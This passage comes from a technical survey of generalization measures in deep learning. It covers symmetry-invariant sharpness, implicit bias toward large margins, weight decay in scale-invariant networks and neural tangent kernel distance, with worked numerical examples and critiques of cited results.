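Adaptive sharpness did tend to be lower in networks trained with higher learning rates (larger training steps), especially among networks with the same augmentation settings. This link is an empirical finding, whereas the link for ordinary sharpness is known to arise because gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum that is too sharp for its step size.

Whether a high learning rate helps depends on the task. It can improve a ResNet trained from scratch, but fine-tuning CLIP with large steps can damage features it learned from a much broader set of images. The CLIP models fine-tuned with higher learning rates were flatter and did worse on the unfamiliar test sets. This plausibly explains the negative correlations there, and it suggests that some earlier positive results came from settings where a high learning rate happened to help.

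### The matrix symmetry of attention

Adaptive sharpness might also have failed on transformers because it does not remove all of their redundancy. Andriushchenko and colleagues checked that it stays the same when one multiplies a transformer's query weights by a number and divides its key weights by the same number. Da Silva and colleagues point out that transformers have a much larger symmetry than this.

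A transformer represents its input as a list of vectors, one for each word fragment or image patch. In an attention layer, the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K turn each vector into a query and a key. The dot product of one position's query and another's key determines how much the first position draws on the second. If the rows of Z are the input vectors, the matrix of dot products is Z W_Q W_Kᵀ Zᵀ, which depends on the two weight matrices only through W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W_Q by W_Q A and W_K by W_K A⁻ᵀ, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse, leaves this product unchanged because W_Q A A⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ.

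Elementwise scaling accounts for A only when A is diagonal. In general, A mixes the columns of the weight matrices, so each new weight is a combination of several old ones. For example, if the input is the number 1 and the query and key weight vectors are both (1, 0), the dot product of the query and key is 1. If A has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), the query becomes (2, 1) and the key becomes (1, −1), and their dot product is still 1. Suppose the loss is half the squared difference between this product and 1. If every weight can change by a fraction ρ, the product can change by about 2ρ in the original network and 6ρ in the new one. For small ρ, adaptive sharpness is therefore nine times higher in the new network, although both networks compute the same function.

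An attention layer has a similar symmetry between the matrices that extract information from each position and those that combine it into an output. Da Silva and colleagues describe a case where all four matrices are d by d, so the layer has 4d² weights. Each of the two symmetries accounts for d² dimensions, so half of the parameter space is redundant.

### Sharpness along curved paths

Da Silva and colleagues treat all weight settings related by the symmetry as a single point in a smaller space, called the quotient. They choose a metric that respects the symmetry and consider only steps perpendicular to the redundant directions. They follow a geodesic, the counterpart of a straight line in a curved space, in each such direction. They define geodesic sharpness as the greatest rise in loss along these geodesics within a given distance.

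The two-weight network illustrates the difference from adaptive sharpness. With a metric that measures relative changes, moving along a geodesic multiplies each weight by e^u, whereas adaptive sharpness multiplies it by 1 + u, the first two terms of the series for e^u. A step perpendicular to the hyperbola uses the same u for both weights. For ρ = 0.1, the greatest rise in loss is 0.0115 with the geodesics and 0.0107 with adaptive sharpness. For ρ = 1, it is 4.85 with the geodesics and 1.83 with adaptive sharpness.

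Da Silva and colleagues report that the higher-order terms are crucial to the correlation between sharpness and generalization. For large vision transformers and language models, they found stronger correlations than any they knew of from earlier work, which supports their argument that failing to remove the symmetry had hidden a relationship. But a strong correlation can also be negative, and sharpness would then predict generalization while contradicting the claim that flatter networks do better. More than one metric respects the symmetry, so the choice of metric also remains open. Da Silva and colleagues used two, and they compare choosing a metric to choosing a preconditioner, which rescales an optimizer's steps.

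### Fisher sharpness when the metric is singular

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* claims invariance under all smooth transformations that preserve the function. But its proof inverts the Fisher matrix G, which is impossible when the network has a continuous symmetry such as layer rescaling. A step that changes no predicted probability has zero length under G, so G has no inverse. In the two-weight network, the direction of this step is (θ1, −θ2). *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* describes the same degeneracy along the symmetry directions of attention. The proof therefore does not cover rescaling in ReLU networks, which is the problem the measure is supposed to solve.

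The paper's experiments use only the diagonal entries of the two matrices and add a small positive number λ to each Fisher entry, giving Σ H_ii/(G_ii + λ). In the two-weight example with squared error, H and G have the same diagonal, and with λ = 0.01 the measure is 1.98 at (1, 1) and 1.50 at (10, 0.1). A smaller λ makes the measure nearly invariant under moderate rescaling, but not under more extreme rescaling. The paper describes the estimator as only approximately invariant.

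It also gives a bound on the generalization gap, but the formula does not support the paper's conclusion that flatter minima generalize better. Sharpness is in the denominator, so the bound gets tighter as sharpness increases. The smallest eigenvalue of G is also in the denominator, so the bound is infinite whenever the network has a continuous symmetry. The paper reports that Fisher sharpness tracked generalization better than ordinary sharpness in its experiments, which used a three-layer network on handwritten digits and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

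Miyagawa avoids inverting a singular matrix by first removing the symmetry and then choosing a metric on the quotient. This works only where every symmetry transformation except the identity changes the weights. The condition fails when a hidden unit's weights are all zero, because rescaling leaves them at zero, and when two hidden units have identical weights, because swapping the units changes no weight.

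Where the condition holds, quotient flatness is the trace of the Hessian on the quotient, so a lower value means a flatter minimum, despite the name. If a network fits its training data exactly and SGD with batch size B and learning rate η is stable at that solution, this trace is at most 2B/η. The limit on sharpness therefore depends on the training settings even after the quotient removes the redundancy, which resembles the learning-rate effect in the transformer experiments.

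Miyagawa also derives an upper bound on test error and checks it on two-layer ReLU networks with four inputs and 25 training examples. All 28 networks that fitted the data satisfied the bound. Each test point lay within 0.15 of a training point, as the theory requires, which makes the task much easier than ordinary image classification. Even when the bound holds, the measure may rank networks incorrectly.

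### Which invariant measure to use

Many sharpness measures are invariant to rescaling, and they can disagree. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) treats invariance as necessary but not sufficient for a measure to predict generalization. Even in the two-weight network, a slope of 3 is sharper than a slope of 1 under the relative metric, while both are equally sharp under the Fisher metric.

Andriushchenko and colleagues show that the right choice of sharpness measure can depend on the data. They study diagonal linear networks, which compute a weighted sum of the inputs with coefficients β_i = u_i v_i. With suitable scaling and training inputs, average-case adaptive sharpness equals Σ|β_i|, while the worst-case version equals the largest |β_i|. Both measures depend only on the function the network computes, but they can rank functions in opposite orders. For coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½),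 the average-case values are 1 and 2, and the worst-case values are 1 and ½. The average-case measure suits data in which only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure suits data in which many inputs matter about equally. In an experiment where 90% of the true coefficients were zero, the average-case measure had a correlation of about 0.8 with test loss.

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found that the link between flatness and generalization can also depend on the setting in two-layer ReLU networks. In some cases, flatness provably implies good generalization. In others, some of the flattest networks generalize poorly, and so do networks trained to minimize sharpness. In a third group, some of the flattest networks generalize poorly, but training to minimize sharpness still finds networks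 that generalize well. Rescaling cannot explain why some of the flattest networks generalize poorly, because a network that is the flattest of all those that fit the data is also the flattest of its own rescaled versions.

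## Weights that keep growing after the training data are fitted

Ordinary training, like rescaling the layers of a finished network, can change the size of the weights while the predicted labels stay the same. Once a classifier gets every training example right, gradient descent on cross-entropy keeps enlarging the weights for as long as training lasts, so both the weight norm and the sharpness keep changing.

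### Why the loss has no minimum

When a classifier has two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and predicts the class from the sign of a single score f(x), cross-entropy reduces to the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), where y is the correct label. This loss is positive at every finite score. If all the training examples are classified correctly, doubling every score lowers the loss on each of them. No finite weights are therefore optimal, as long as larger weights can produce larger scores.

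In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) give a short proof that gradient descent with a small enough step size makes the weights of a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x, grow without limit when the data are separable. Data are separable if some weight vector w* classifies every example correctly. The inner product of w* with the gradient of the loss is then a sum of strictly negative terms, one for each example, so the gradient is not zero at any finite w. Yet gradient descent drives the gradient towards zero at these step sizes, which is possible only if w does not stay bounded.

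The smallest case has one weight, f(x) = wx, and one training example with x = 1 and y = +1. With infinitely small steps, the weight grows at the rate 1/(1 + e^w). Starting from zero, it satisfies w + e^w = t + 1 at time t, so for large t the weight is close to log t and the loss is close to 1/t. The sharpness is the second derivative of the loss, e^w/(1 + e^w)², which is also close to 1/t.

| Training time t | Weight | Squared norm | Loss | Sharpness |
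|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 20.9 | 0.0103 | 0.0102 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 84.8 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 190.9 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

Once w is positive, the classifier assigns +1 to positive inputs and −1 to negative ones, however large w becomes. Between the second row and the last, the squared norm grows ninefold, which would make the classifier less simple, while the sharpness falls by a factor of about ten thousand, which would make it simpler. The sharpness falls because the logistic curve flattens where scores are large, so all its derivatives shrink along with the loss. Logit normalization is meant to remove this drift from sharpness.

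The classifier's labels stay the same, but its real-valued outputs change. For example, the score at x = 1 triples from 4.57 to 13.82. Function-space measures that use scores or probabilities therefore change too, and not always in the same direction. The slope of the class probability with respect to the input rises from 1.14 to 3.45 at x = 0, the boundary between the classes, and falls from 0.046 to about 0.00001 at x = 1.

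### The direction in which the weights grow

With more than one weight, the direction of w matters as well as its length, because the direction determines the labels. Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent on separable data gives

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and otherwise grows no faster than log log t. The direction of w(t) therefore approaches that of ŵ, which is the classifier with the largest margin, the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. The limit does not depend on the starting point, or on the step size so long as it is small enough.

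This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. An example with score s on the correct side contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−s). If one example has a score of 1 and another a score of 2, the first counts about 2.7 times as much. If the weights grow tenfold, the scores become 10 and 20, and the first counts about 22,000 times as much. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary affect the direction of the updates, so the weights become a combination of those examples, which is a defining property of the largest-margin classifier.

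However, the direction converges very slowly. The loss falls like 1/t, but for almost all datasets the distance between the current direction and its limit shrinks only like 1/log t. Once the training data are fitted, their predicted labels stay fixed, but the boundary keeps turning and can still change the predicted labels of other inputs.

Soudry and colleagues observed this pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay. The norm is that of the last layer.

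| Epoch | Norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubles while the validation error falls. The loss rises because examples that the network still misclassifies have a larger loss as the scores grow. In the one-weight case, a validation example with x = 1 and the label −1 has a loss of about w, so its loss triples between time 100 and time 1,000,000 although its predicted label never changes. The result of a test of whether the weight norm predicts generalization can therefore depend on whether generalization is measured by loss or by error rate. In this run, the generalization gap in loss grows from 0.42 to 1.18 as the norm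 increases, but the networks with larger weights have lower validation error.

### Normalized margin in deeper networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend these results to homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks with L layers and no biases, where multiplying all weights by c multiplies every output by c^L. Let q_n be the score of training example n on the correct side of zero or, with several classes, the lead of the correct class over its strongest rival. The normalized margin is

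γ̄(θ) = min_n q_n(θ) / ‖θ‖^L,

where θ is the vector of all weights. Multiplying θ by c multiplies the top and the bottom by c^L, so the normalized margin depends only on the direction of θ.

Their analysis starts once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every example is correct. For the logistic loss summed over examples this threshold is ln 2, since a single misclassified example already costs at least that much. From then on the loss tends to zero and the norm to infinity, at the rates

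loss ∝ 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/L)) and ‖θ‖ ∝ (log t)^(1/L),

up to constant factors. With L = 1 these are the rates of the linear case. In deeper networks the same growth of the scores takes much less growth of the weights. Squaring a long training time doubles log t, which doubles the norm in a one-layer network but raises it by only about 7% in a ten-layer one. A nearly constant weight norm in a deep network is therefore weak evidence that its scores have stopped growing.

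The normalized margin can dip for short periods, but Lyu and Li construct a smoothed version that never decreases. For the exponential loss e^(−q), summed over N examples, the smoothed margin is log(1/loss)/‖θ‖^L. It is at most log N/‖θ‖^L below the normalized margin, and this gap vanishes as the weights grow. To prove that the smoothed margin never decreases, they split each movement of the weights into a part that lengthens θ and a part that turns it, and show that the smoothed margin rises whenever θ turns.

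The guarantee for the end point is weaker than in the linear case. The direction of θ approaches a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, of the problem of minimizing ‖θ‖² subject to q_n ≥ 1 for all examples. In a linear model, any such point is the best solution, but in a deep network a much larger margin may exist elsewhere. For ReLU networks the proof also assumes infinitely small steps, because the version for ordinary gradient descent requires outputs that vary smoothly with the weights.

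The normalized margin is still a parameter-space measure. In the two-weight network, the training input 1 has a score of 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but the normalized margins are 0.5 and about 0.01. Lyu and Li also define a variant that divides by the product of the layers' norms, which gives 1 for both networks. Both versions contain some information about the function. For fully connected ReLU networks, the normalized margin of a training example is a lower bound on its distance from the nearest input with a different predicted label, and that distance depends only on the predicted labels. In the example the distance is 1, so both bounds hold, but 0.01 is far below the actual distance. A small normalized margin may therefore reflect unbalanced layers rather than a nearby boundary.

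### True and random labels

Margins are a poor guide to generalization unless they are normalized. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network for images, on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random labels, from which a network can learn nothing that helps it on new images. The distributions of raw margins over the training images looked similar at the end of both runs.

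They then divided each margin by a quantity they call spectral complexity. The spectral norm s_i of layer i is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. For ReLU layers, the product of the s_i is an upper limit on how fast the network's output can change with its input. Let b_i be the sum, over the units in layer i, of the lengths of their incoming weight vectors. In its simplest form the spectral complexity is

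R = (∏ s_i) · (Σ (b_i/s_i)^(2/3))^(3/2).

Layer rescaling leaves R unchanged because the factors cancel in the product and in each ratio. After this division, the two distributions separated, and the margins were clearly larger for true labels. They were also much larger for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that many methods classify with about 1% error, than for CIFAR-10. By this measure, CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images in 100 classes, was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, consistent with the network's high test error on CIFAR-100.

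The normalized margins also settled during training while the weights were still growing. Bartlett and colleagues turned off weight decay and normalization layers for these runs. In a separate comparison, adding weight decay did not visibly shift the margins.

The divisor comes from a theorem: with high probability, the test error is at most the share of training examples whose margin is below γ, plus a term proportional to R/(γn) up to logarithmic factors, plus a small sampling term. Here n is the number of training examples. The bound holds for every γ, so a network whose normalized margins are larger throughout than another's has a smaller upper bound on its test error, although its actual error could still be higher.

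### Setting the normalized margin directly

The margins in Bartlett and colleagues' runs were a by-product of training, but in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) chose the margins in advance. They scaled all inputs to the same length, reset the weight norm of every layer after each step, and used a squared loss that is lowest when each training example has a chosen margin α.

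They trained fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST images with true or random labels. They first left the weights unconstrained, with a target of 1 for the true labels and 10 for the random labels, and reproduced the earlier result. The network trained on true labels had larger spectrally normalized margins and 81% test accuracy, against 8.3% for the network trained on random labels. When they then constrained the weights and raised the target for the random labels to 100, the network that had memorized random labels had the larger normalized margins, with a test accuracy of 10%.

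This is consistent with the theorem but limits how much the theorem can explain. The upper limit on the memorizing network's error must be at least about 90%, because that is its true error. The limit for the network with smaller margins must be even higher, although that network gets only 19% of test images wrong.

Farhang and colleagues also trained pairs of networks to have nearly identical normalized margins, this time using the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights in each layer). Both networks in a pair learned the same 500 MNIST images, but one also had to fit 1,000 randomly labelled images with the same target margin. The two networks' test performance differed widely. In a much smaller experiment with five training images, they drew random weights until a network fitted the images, then trained a partner by gradient descent to match its margins. Over 1,000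 such pairs, the two methods gave different average accuracies despite the matched margins.

They did find that test performance closely followed the margin in a standard training set-up where they varied only the target margin. The normalized margin thus seems informative when comparing networks that learn the same task in the same way, which is a much narrower claim than saying it explains generalization.

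The choice of norm can also change which of two networks has the larger normalized margin. Suppose the networks differ only in one 2-by-2 layer, which is the identity matrix in network A and a diagonal matrix with entries √2 and 0 in network B. Both matrices have a Frobenius norm of √2, but their spectral norms are 1 and √2. If the smallest raw margins are 1 for A and 1.2 for B, dividing by the Frobenius norm gives 0.71 for A and 0.85 for B, while dividing by the spectral norm gives 1 for A and 0.85 for B.

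### How the optimizer selects the norm

Gradient descent leads to the largest margin in the Euclidean norm, but other optimizers lead to other margins. Soudry and colleagues observed that Adam did not reach the Euclidean solution on a simple dataset. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) works out which margin several optimizers maximize in multiclass linear classifiers when the learning rate decreases over time.

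Sign descent changes every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of each gradient entry. It maximizes the margin relative to the max-norm, the largest absolute weight. Adam without its stability constant also maximizes this margin. Spectral descent treats the gradient as a matrix and replaces its nonzero singular values with 1, so it moves equally far along each of the matrix's principal directions. It maximizes the margin relative to the spectral norm. Muon, an optimizer that has become popular for large networks, is a practical variant of spectral descent, but the proof concerns the idealized method.

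The difference can change the predicted labels, even with a single training example. Suppose the input is (3, 1), the label is +1, and the weights start at zero. Gradient descent moves the weights along (3, 1), while sign descent moves them along (1, 1). Gradient descent has the larger margin relative to the Euclidean norm (3.16 versus 2.83), but sign descent has the larger margin relative to the max-norm (4 versus 3.33). Both classifiers label the training example correctly, but for the input (1, −2) gradient descent gives a positive score and sign descent a negative one. The norm that an optimizer implicitly keeps small can therefore determine which function it finds, and a researcher who measures a different norm may rank the solutions in the wrong order for their question.

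In practice, Adam includes a small stability constant (10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch) to prevent division by zero when it scales each step by the recent size of the gradient. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, Adam first moved towards the max-norm solution, then turned towards the Euclidean one much later, when the gradients had become small compared with the constant. They consider the training time this requires unrealistically long, so the max-norm result is the relevant one for practical purposes. These theorems concern linear models. For homogeneous networks, Fan and colleagues cite related work by others, which again proves convergence to a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point.

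The optimizer also affects how much the norm drifts. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50, a deep image network, on clothing images with a learning rate of 0.01. After the network fitted every training example, its weight norm kept rising under Adam but stayed nearly constant under SGD with momentum. The path norm also drifted, but the generalization error was similar in both runs.

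### Networks with normalization layers

Most modern networks contain normalization layers. Batch normalization, for example, takes the values that a unit computes for a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If a unit's incoming weights become ten times as large, its values might change from 1, 2 and 3 to 10, 20 and 30, but the normalized values stay the same. *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning* (Li and Arora, 2019) calls networks with this property scale-invariant. The last layer is usually an exception, but one can fix it at random values without harming performance.

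Here, multiplying all the weights by a factor c leaves the network's outputs unchanged on every input. The training loss therefore stays the same, but its curvature is divided by c². Making the weights ten times larger makes the network a hundred times flatter by the usual measure.

It follows that the gradient is always perpendicular to the weight vector, since moving along that vector does not change the loss, and that it becomes c times smaller when the weights become c times larger. By Pythagoras's theorem, each step of plain gradient descent increases the squared norm of the weights by the squared length of the step. The weights therefore grow in these networks too, but not because larger scores reduce the loss. The growth only makes later steps turn the weight vector less, as if the learning rate had been divided by ‖θ‖².

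Weight decay counteracts that growth, which gives it a different role from the one its name suggests. Li and Arora prove that, in a scale-invariant network, training with weight decay is exactly equivalent to training without it at an exponentially growing learning rate. The argument is short if one leaves out momentum. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step is

θ_(t+1) = ρθ_t − η∇L(θ_t), where ρ = 1 − λη.

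Define enlarged weights θ̃_t = ρ^(−t) θ_t. They compute the same function as θ_t at every step. Dividing the update by ρ^(t+1), and using the fact that ∇L(θ_t) = ρ^(−t) ∇L(θ̃_t), gives

θ̃_(t+1) = θ̃_t − ηρ^(−2t−1) ∇L(θ̃_t).

This is gradient descent with no weight decay and a learning rate that grows by a factor of ρ^(−2) at each step. The weights grow without bound in this run and stay bounded in the other, but both runs produce the same sequence of functions.

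Momentum, which adds a fraction γ of the previous step to the current one, changes only the growth factor. Li and Arora tested the result on a 32-layer residual network and CIFAR-10. With standard settings, the equivalent learning rate starts at 0.1 and grows by a factor of 1.481 every epoch. The weight norm then grows by the square root of that factor, or about 22% per epoch, and is more than six million times larger after 80 epochs. In the matching run with weight decay, the norm stays roughly constant.

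The equivalence is evidence against the idea that weight decay leads to simpler functions by keeping weights small, since an equivalent run produces the same functions with enormous weights. In Li and Arora's toy example, weight decay even does harm. They train a single linear layer on separable data. Gradient descent approaches the best solution with weight decay alone or with batch normalization alone. With both, it repeatedly moves away from the solution, because weight decay shrinks the weights near the optimum until the steps become too large relative to them.

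Zhang and Louis extend the equivalence by letting weight decay vary over time, which makes it possible to adjust how fast the weights inflate. For a suitable α below 1, a growing learning rate and a changing weight decay make the weights at step t α^(−t) times as large as in the original run, and the network again computes the same function as the original at every step. With momentum 0.9, learning rate 0.1 and weight decay 0.0005, their conditions allow α = 0.9, which makes the weights about 38,000 times as large after 100 steps.

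They propose the construction as a test for generalization measures, because any measure that depends on the size of the weights will change enormously while the test error cannot change. Dividing the margin by the weight norm does not solve this problem in a scale-invariant network. The margin stays fixed while the weights grow, so the ratio falls towards zero unless the divisor also accounts for the normalization layers. In networks without normalization layers, the margin and the divisor grow together and their ratio can settle, as it did in AlexNet.

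## Distance from initialization and the kernel norm

The weight norm is the distance between a network's weights and zero. But training starts from random weights, which already have a large norm in a wide network. Several researchers have therefore measured how far the weights move from their starting point. In an idealized form of training, this distance equals a function-space measure.

### Why measure from the starting weights

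In a layer with H inputs and H outputs, standard initialization draws each of the H² weights with a variance of about 1/H, which gives an expected squared norm of about H² × 1/H = H. A layer of 4,000 units therefore starts with about four times the squared norm of a layer of 1,000 units.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, use this to argue against the raw norm. An untrained network's weights do not depend on the training or test data, so its generalization gap is small at any width. Yet in a network with d layers and width H, the product of the squared layer norms used in earlier generalization bounds grows like H^(d−2) at initialization. In a five-layer network, doubling the width makes this product eight times as large.

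*Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar pattern in two-layer networks of different widths trained on CIFAR-10. As width increased, the norm of the first layer fell at first and then rose, while its distance from initialization decreased. In small networks, a hidden unit's trained weights were almost perpendicular to its initial weights, but in large networks they pointed in nearly the same direction. Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that a very wide random layer already contains most of the features the task needs, so training mainly has to select among them.

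Nagarajan and Kolter found that in networks with four hidden layers, the distance from initialization mostly stayed constant or fell as width increased, though it sometimes rose slightly at very large widths. The distance increased with the share of training labels they randomized, which suggests that the weights must move farther to memorize labels than to learn a real pattern.

Distance from initialization is still a parameter-space measure. If the two-weight network starts at (1, 1), rescaling it to (10, 0.1) increases its distance from 0 to about 9.04 without changing the function it computes. The distance is therefore informative only if training, rather than a later transformation, produced the final weights.

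In fine-tuning, the natural reference point is the pretrained weights. Zhang and Louis list both distance from initialization and movement from pretraining as measures robust to width. But pretrained weights already contain learned information, so a small distance means only that fine-tuning changed the weights little. The function may already have been complex before fine-tuning.

### Weight movement in a linearized network

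Let w₀ be the starting weights and f₀ the function they compute. Let φ(x) be the gradient of the network's output at input x with respect to the weights, evaluated at w₀. If the weights change by a small amount Δ, the output is approximately f₀(x) + φ(x)·Δ. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call training "lazy" when this approximation holds throughout. The approximation is linear in the weights but can be a complicated function of x.

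Suppose there are n training examples. Let J be the matrix whose rows are φ(x₁), …, φ(x_n), and let r be the vector of residuals, the differences between the correct outputs and the initial ones. The linearized network fits the data if JΔ = r. With more weights than examples, this equation usually has many solutions. Provided K = JJᵀ is invertible, the shortest solution is

Δ = JᵀK⁻¹r, with ‖Δ‖² = rᵀK⁻¹JJᵀK⁻¹r = rᵀK⁻¹r.

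Any other solution equals Δ + v for some v with Jv = 0. This v is perpendicular to Δ, so adding it makes the change longer.

With squared error and small enough steps, gradient descent finds the shortest solution without any penalty on distance. Every step is a linear combination of the rows of J, so the sum of the steps is too, and Δ is the only solution of this form. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) derives the same formula by adding up the steps.

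Each entry of K is a dot product φ(x_i)·φ(x_j), which measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the output on the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named this function of two inputs the neural tangent kernel. The kernel norm of a function g is the length of the shortest vector v for which g(x) = φ(x)·v at every input x. For a fixed kernel, the norm depends only on g.

Training changes the function by g(x) = φ(x)·Δ. Δ is the shortest vector that fits the training data, and any vector that produces the same g also fits the data, so no shorter vector produces g. The squared kernel norm of g is therefore ‖Δ‖² = rᵀK⁻¹r, and the parameter-space and function-space measures are equal. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) describes training as selecting, among the functions that fit the data, the one closest to the initial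 function in kernel norm.

The linearized network can still have directions in which the weights move without changing any output. Gradient descent never moves along them because they are perpendicular to every φ(x_i). The equality therefore holds for the weights that gradient descent reaches, but not for every set of weights that computes the same function.

### An example with two training examples

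Take a linearized network with three weights, where φ(x₁) = (1, 1, 0) and φ(x₂) = (0, 1, 1). The middle weight affects both outputs, and each of the others affects only one. K then has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and K⁻¹ has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). Suppose the initial outputs are zero, so the residuals equal the labels.

| Labels | Shortest weight change | Squared length |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1/3, 2/3, 1/3) | 2/3 |
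| (1, −1) | (1, 0, −1) | 2 |

Raising the middle weight improves the fit to both examples when their labels are equal. If the labels are opposite, any change to that weight improves the fit to one example and worsens the fit to the other, so the two remaining weights must separate the examples on their own. The function that separates them has three times the squared kernel norm of the function that fits equal labels.

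The eigenvectors of K give the same result in a form that extends to larger datasets. The labels (1, 1) lie along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3, and (1, −1) along one with eigenvalue 1. In general, the squared distance is the sum of (v_i·r)²/λ_i over the unit eigenvectors v_i, so labels that lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues can be fit with a small change in the parameters.

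The eigenvalues also determine how fast the network learns. With learning rate η, each step multiplies the error along v_i by 1 − ηλ_i. With η = 0.1, ten steps reduce the error to about 3% of its initial value for the labels (1, 1), but only to about 35% for (1, −1). The labels that require more movement also take longer to fit.

### True and random labels in wide networks

Arora and colleagues apply this analysis to two-layer ReLU networks. They fix the output weights at 1 or −1, train only the first layer and start with weights so small that the initial outputs are close to zero. For inputs of length 1 and very large widths, the kernel approaches

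K_ij = (x_i·x_j)(π − θ_ij)/(2π),

where θ_ij is the angle between x_i and x_j. The factor (π − θ_ij)/(2π) is the share of random hidden units that are active for both inputs. If the angle is 60 degrees, this share is one third and the entry is 1/6. Each diagonal entry is 1/2.

They prove that, with high probability, the test loss of a trained network is at most

√(2yᵀK⁻¹y/n),

plus a smaller term, where y is the vector of labels. The proof first shows that the weights move little more than √(yᵀK⁻¹y), then limits how well networks within that distance of the start could fit random noise. The width does not appear in the main term, and one can compute this term from the data without training a network.

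The bound shrinks quickly for simple target functions. If the correct output is β·x for a vector β of length 1, then yᵀK⁻¹y is at most 9 for any number of examples n, so the main term is at most √(18/n), which is 0.1 for 1,800 examples. For random labels of 1 and −1, the average of yᵀK⁻¹y is the sum of 1/λ_i. The eigenvalues λ_i average 1/2, so this sum is at least 2n, and the quantity under the square root averages at least 4. The bound is then typically useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1, as it should be for labels with no pattern.

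In experiments on two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, Arora and colleagues found that the true labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly. Networks also fitted the true labels faster. As the researchers randomized more of the labels, the main term rose, closely tracking the test error.

This is good evidence that the kernel norm captures a real difference between learnable and random labels. The norm is less useful for comparing trained networks, because two wide networks of the same design trained on the same data have the same yᵀK⁻¹y. The theory also requires extremely wide networks. In the theorem on training speed, the required width grows at least with the seventh power of n, the number of training examples, so doubling the training set requires at least 128 times as many hidden units.

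According to *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019), Cao and Gu proved a similar bound for deeper networks, with an extra factor equal to the number of layers.

### How output scale makes training lazy

Jacot and colleagues prove that, as the hidden layers of a fully connected network become infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a fixed function and remains constant during training. In a finite network, the kernel depends on the random initial weights and changes as training updates them. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists further assumptions, including an infinitesimal learning rate and an infinite training time.

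Chizat and colleagues argue that the scale of the output matters more than the width. If the initial output is zero and the output is multiplied by a large number α, the weights need to move only about 1/α as far to produce the same change in output. The derivatives of the output with respect to the weights therefore barely change, a regime called lazy training. Increasing the width leads to this regime only if the output is scaled suitably. In their two-layer experiments, dividing the output by the square root of the width led to lazy training and poor test performance as the networks grew. When they divided by the width itself, training was not lazy and the test loss stayed close to zero.

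The two-weight network shows the transition. Let its output for positive inputs x be α(θ1θ2 − 1)x, and let the weights start at (1, 1), where the output is zero. If the network is trained with very small gradient steps on a single example with input 1 and correct output 1, the two weights stay equal and end at θ1 = θ2 = √(1 + 1/α). The initial kernel is 2α², so the lazy formula predicts a squared distance of 1/(2α²).

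| α | Actual squared distance | Lazy prediction | Growth of the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.343 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.00476 | 0.005 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.0000498 | 0.00005 | 1% |

At α = 1, the kernel doubles during training, so the last part of the change in output requires less parameter movement than predicted from the initial kernel. At α = 100, the predicted distance from initialization is within 1% of the actual distance.

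Networks that perform well in practice seem to be far from this regime. Chizat and colleagues trained wide versions of two convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. With standard training, the networks reached test accuracies of 89.7% and 91.0%. With α = 10⁷, which made training effectively linear, the accuracies fell to 61.7% and 56.7%.

Part of this gap arises because the linearized networks had difficulty fitting the data. They reached only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on the training images, because K had some very small eigenvalues and training was slow along the corresponding eigenvectors. Chizat and colleagues also cite a linearized network of a different design that reached 77.4%. This is still well below the standard networks, so the kernel norm at initialization probably does not fully explain their performance.

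### The same function with different kernels

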